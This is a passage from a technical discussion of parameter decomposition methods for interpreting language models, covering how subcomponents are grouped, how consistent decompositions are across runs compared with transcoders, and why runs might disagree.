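| 0.1 | 3,925 | 3,993 | Combined |
| 0.5 | 12,105 | 11,967 | Separate |

VPD's language model run used β = 0.5. With β = 0.1, the same weights and data would favour the other decomposition, even with perfect training. Both descriptions could be accurate, since they differ only in whether they count two overlapping mechanisms as one.

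The weight on importance is one of the settings that the researchers had to tune most carefully. If it is too high, the decomposition collapses and reproduces the model badly, and if it is too low, too many subcomponents are active at once. Cao and colleagues had similar trouble with larger models, where the penalty was often too weak or too strong. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* suggests training a method to predict the level of detail at which each subcomponent becomes necessary, instead of whether it is necessary at one fixed level. A single decomposition could then provide both short, rough descriptions and long, accurate ones.

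### Grouping subcomponents

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* introduces an automatic method for grouping the subcomponents that belong to one mechanism. The method looks for the grouping with the shortest description. The cost of a grouping is

Σ sᵢ·(log₂ k + α·rᵢ),

where k is the number of groups, sᵢ is the number of positions at which the model needs any member of group i, and rᵢ is the group's total rank. The first term is the number of bits it takes to name one group out of k, so it favours fewer groups that are used less often in total. The second term is the cost of inspecting everything in a group, including members that a particular input does not need. The setting α determines the balance between them.

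For two subcomponents that are used equally often, merging lowers the cost if

α < c/(1 − c) · ½·log₂ k,

where c is the probability that the model needs one when it needs the other. With 10,000 groups, α = 6.6 merges them if they occur together more than half the time, and α = 60 merges them only if they do so more than 90 per cent of the time. The two pieces of the identity matrix always occur together when every input uses both, so they merge at any value of α. The grouping then recovers the one thing on which all the splits agree. For pieces that occur together 70 per cent of the time, the answer depends on α.

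The procedure also involves chance. It starts with every subcomponent in its own group and merges two groups at a time, but it picks the best-scoring merger only about 18 per cent of the time, to avoid getting stuck. It then keeps the grouping from the point where further mergers would start to worsen the score.

The researchers did not tune α carefully, because most subcomponents were interpretable without grouping. Their method also groups only subcomponents that are important at the same position in a text. The query and key subcomponents of an induction head may be important at different positions, so the method could fail to group them even though they form one mechanism.

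Another drawback of grouping subcomponents after training is that VPD holds them to a stricter test than the finished component would have to pass. If two subcomponents belong to one mechanism, it should be enough that removing equal fractions of both does no harm, but VPD removes them independently. The researchers do not know whether this matters much in practice.

### Repeating the decomposition

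One way to test whether a method finds a single decomposition is to run it several times on the same network from different random starting points. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* ran VPD five times on the 67-million-weight language model, using the settings of the main decomposition. For each subcomponent in one run, the researchers found the most similar one in another run, then averaged the cosine similarities of these best matches. An average of 1 would mean that every subcomponent had an exact counterpart.

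The researchers repeated the comparison for transcoders. Some of these replace one feedforward layer at a time, and others, called cross-layer transcoders, read from one layer and write to several.

| What the runs are compared on | Average best match | At the random starting point |
|---|---|---|
| VPD: write vectors (u) | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| VPD: read vectors (v) | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| VPD: whole rank-one matrices (uvᵀ) | 0.28 | 0.01 |
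| VPD: groups of subcomponents | 0.32 | – |
| Per-layer transcoders trained on the model's output | 0.44 | – |
| Cross-layer transcoders trained on the model's output | 0.35 | – |
| Per-layer transcoders trained on each layer's activity | 0.81 | – |
| Cross-layer transcoders trained on each layer's activity | 0.61 | – |

The VPD runs clearly have something in common, since their similarity is far above its starting value, but they are a long way from finding the same parts. The figure for whole matrices is lower than the two above it mainly because the similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their read and write vectors, and 0.48 × 0.52 is about 0.25.

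An average of 0.28 for whole matrices could come from very different situations. It could be that 27 per cent of the subcomponents have exact counterparts and the rest match no better than at the start, or that every subcomponent has a rough counterpart and none has an exact one. In the first case, researchers could trust the part of the decomposition that recurs. The full distribution of best matches would distinguish the two cases.

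Grouping subcomponents that always work together raises the similarity between VPD runs only from 0.28 to 0.32. This suggests that the runs differ in more than how they split each group. Two splits with the same sum can have low similarity, as when the identity matrix is split into axis pieces or diagonal pieces and each axis piece has a similarity of only 0.5 with each diagonal piece. If the runs differed only in this way, grouping should bring the similarity close to 1. The evidence is not strong, because the groups themselves depend on an untuned setting and on chance.

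Agreement between transcoders depended more on the training signal than on the type of transcoder. Those trained to reproduce each layer's activity agreed much better than those trained, like VPD, only on the model's final output. This makes sense because many patterns of internal activity can lead to nearly the same output. The VPD researchers do not want to match the internal activity perfectly, since some of it is interference from features in superposition and plays no role in the model's performance. They did train a version of VPD whose loss includes internal activity, which reduced the error in that activity from 0.41 to 0.33, so most of it remained. It would still be useful to know how consistent this version is.

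A decomposition can be the same on every run and still be wrong. Singular value decomposition gives the same answer every time, apart from sign flips and ties between singular values, yet it cannot find the five columns in the toy network with five inputs. The researchers regard agreement between runs as desirable but care more about whether the parts reflect how the network works.

### The number of parts in use

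The VPD runs agree much better on how many parts the network has. The researchers varied the number of available subcomponents from about 19,500 to about 156,000, which is half to four times the number in the main decomposition. The number active at least once in a million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. (The 9,972 mentioned earlier uses a different criterion, based on average importance.) How well the subcomponents reproduced the model and how many each input needed also stayed about the same. In transcoders, by contrast, the number of units in use grew roughly in proportion to the number available.

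This is good evidence that VPD does not simply divide mechanisms more finely when given more capacity. A second check is less convincing. It found that 2.7 per cent of subcomponents in the smallest run had two or more matches in the largest, where a match meant write vectors with a similarity above 0.5. The figure for per-layer transcoders with 4,000 and 32,000 units was 57 per cent. But the average best match between VPD runs with equal capacity had a similarity of only 0.48, so many subcomponents probably had no match at all, which would keep the percentage low even if VPD were splitting mechanisms.

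A stable number of parts is also compatible with many different decompositions. The 2×2 identity matrix needs at least two rank-one pieces, and there is no reason to use more when the data use both directions, but the pieces can point in any two independent directions. The capacity experiment rules out the possibility that adding capacity keeps producing smaller parts, but it doesn't rule out different decompositions with the same number of parts.

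### Consistency in smaller problems

On the simplest toy networks, SPD found the same decomposition from different starting points. On networks that spread about 100 functions over two or three layers, the results depended on the starting point, and *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* suggests that some starting points were unfavourable. There was good reason to expect one particular split of the input matrices in these networks, so a run that missed it had probably failed to find the best decomposition rather than finding an equally good alternative.

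Vigouroux and Sharkey found strong agreement between two runs of their method from different starting points on the same four-layer language model that VPD had decomposed. They decomposed only what the model needs to complete "import numpy as" and "import pandas as". Matching subcomponents had highly similar read vectors, and most of their write vectors were also highly similar. The write vectors in the query and key matrices agreed somewhat less.

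Degeneracy could explain the exceptions. A query affects the output only through its dot products with the keys, and two short prompts contain few keys. Any part of a query subcomponent's write vector that is perpendicular to all of these keys has no effect on the output for these prompts, so one run could assign that part to the subcomponent and another to the leftover matrix. Training on ordinary text as well should remove some, but not necessarily all, of this freedom.

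They also checked whether decompositions of different sets of prompts were consistent with each other. Decomposing both prompts at once gave 77 subcomponents, of which 69 had a strong match in at least one of the separate decompositions: 18 only in the numpy decomposition, 19 only in the pandas decomposition and 32 in both. The other eight had no strong match.

These results show that parameter decomposition can be consistent in a real language model, at least for short, memorised sequences. Better training might not make a full decomposition equally consistent, because completing two fixed phrases may allow fewer alternatives than predicting all kinds of text.

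### Why the runs disagree

The VPD researchers think it quite possible that a network has many equally good decompositions and that each run finds a different one. They argue that neural networks learn well because so many settings of their weights are good solutions, and that there might likewise be a whole space of best decompositions, all faithful to how the network works. This argument is weak by itself because the runs all decompose the same fixed weights, and the existence of other good weights does not imply that these weights have many good decompositions. The redundant parts A and B are stronger evidence because they give two descriptions of one network that pass the test equally well and incur the same penalty. Nobody knows how common such ties are in language models.

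Alternatively, a best decomposition may exist but training may not reach it. There is direct evidence that VPD's training falls short of its goal of making unimportant subcomponents removable in any combination. The table shows the earlier 20-step result alongside results from longer searches for harmful combinations. In every search, each subcomponent kept the same setting across 128 texts.

| Steps in the search | KL divergence from the original predictions |
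|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, a model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary equal probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. The altered model becomes worse than that model somewhere between 80 and 160 steps.

These runs therefore do not satisfy the conditions that were supposed to single out a decomposition. They are approximate solutions, which usually far outnumber exact ones. Some of the failure may be unavoidable, because a search can add up small interference from unused circuits that normally cancels out. The researchers do not know how much robustness to require, but suspect that much more is possible than they achieved.

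Another possibility is that the runs differ only in directions that do not affect the model. Suppose one run's subcomponent has the read vector (1, 0) and another's has (1, 1.73). Their cosine similarity is 0.5. But if the first coordinate of the activity typically has size 1 and the second has size 0.01, the two subcomponents respond almost identically to the data. After scaling each coordinate by its typical size, the vectors become (1, 0) and (1, 0.0173), with a similarity of 0.9998. Since both runs have to add up to the same weights, other subcomponents or the leftover matrix must make up the difference. Write vectors can likewise differ in directions that do not affect later layers.

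The published similarities cannot separate these explanations, but further measurements could.

| Measurement | Many equally good decompositions | Incomplete training | Differences that do not matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity after longer training and stronger searches | Stays low | Rises | Stays low |
| Total loss in different runs | The same | Uneven, or higher than necessary | The same |
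| Similarity that ignores directions with no effect | Stays low | Stays low | Close to 1 |
| Recovery of a known mechanism inserted into the network | In every run | In some runs only | In every run |

The third measurement would take the least compute, because it needs no new training. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* already uses a similar measure to compare attention heads, scaling each direction by how much the activity varies along it. Comparing subcomponents would also require scaling the write directions by how strongly later layers respond to them. Comparing the positions where matching subcomponents are important, and the effects of removing them, would show whether they do the same job.

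For the last measurement, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* suggests inserting an identity matrix into a language model and checking whether the method recovers it as a single high-rank component. The correct result is known, so a run that missed it would show that the training or the grouping had failed. The first measurement is harder to interpret because stronger searches also make the test stricter. The similarity could rise because the test excludes decompositions that researchers would otherwise have accepted, as well as because the training improves.

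More than one explanation is probably true. Incomplete training is the best supported, given the losses under longer searches, and it could account for much of the disagreement. Fixing it could still leave no unique answer, because a better-trained method would have to choose between A and B in a redundant network, and between one subcomponent and two when mechanisms overlap.
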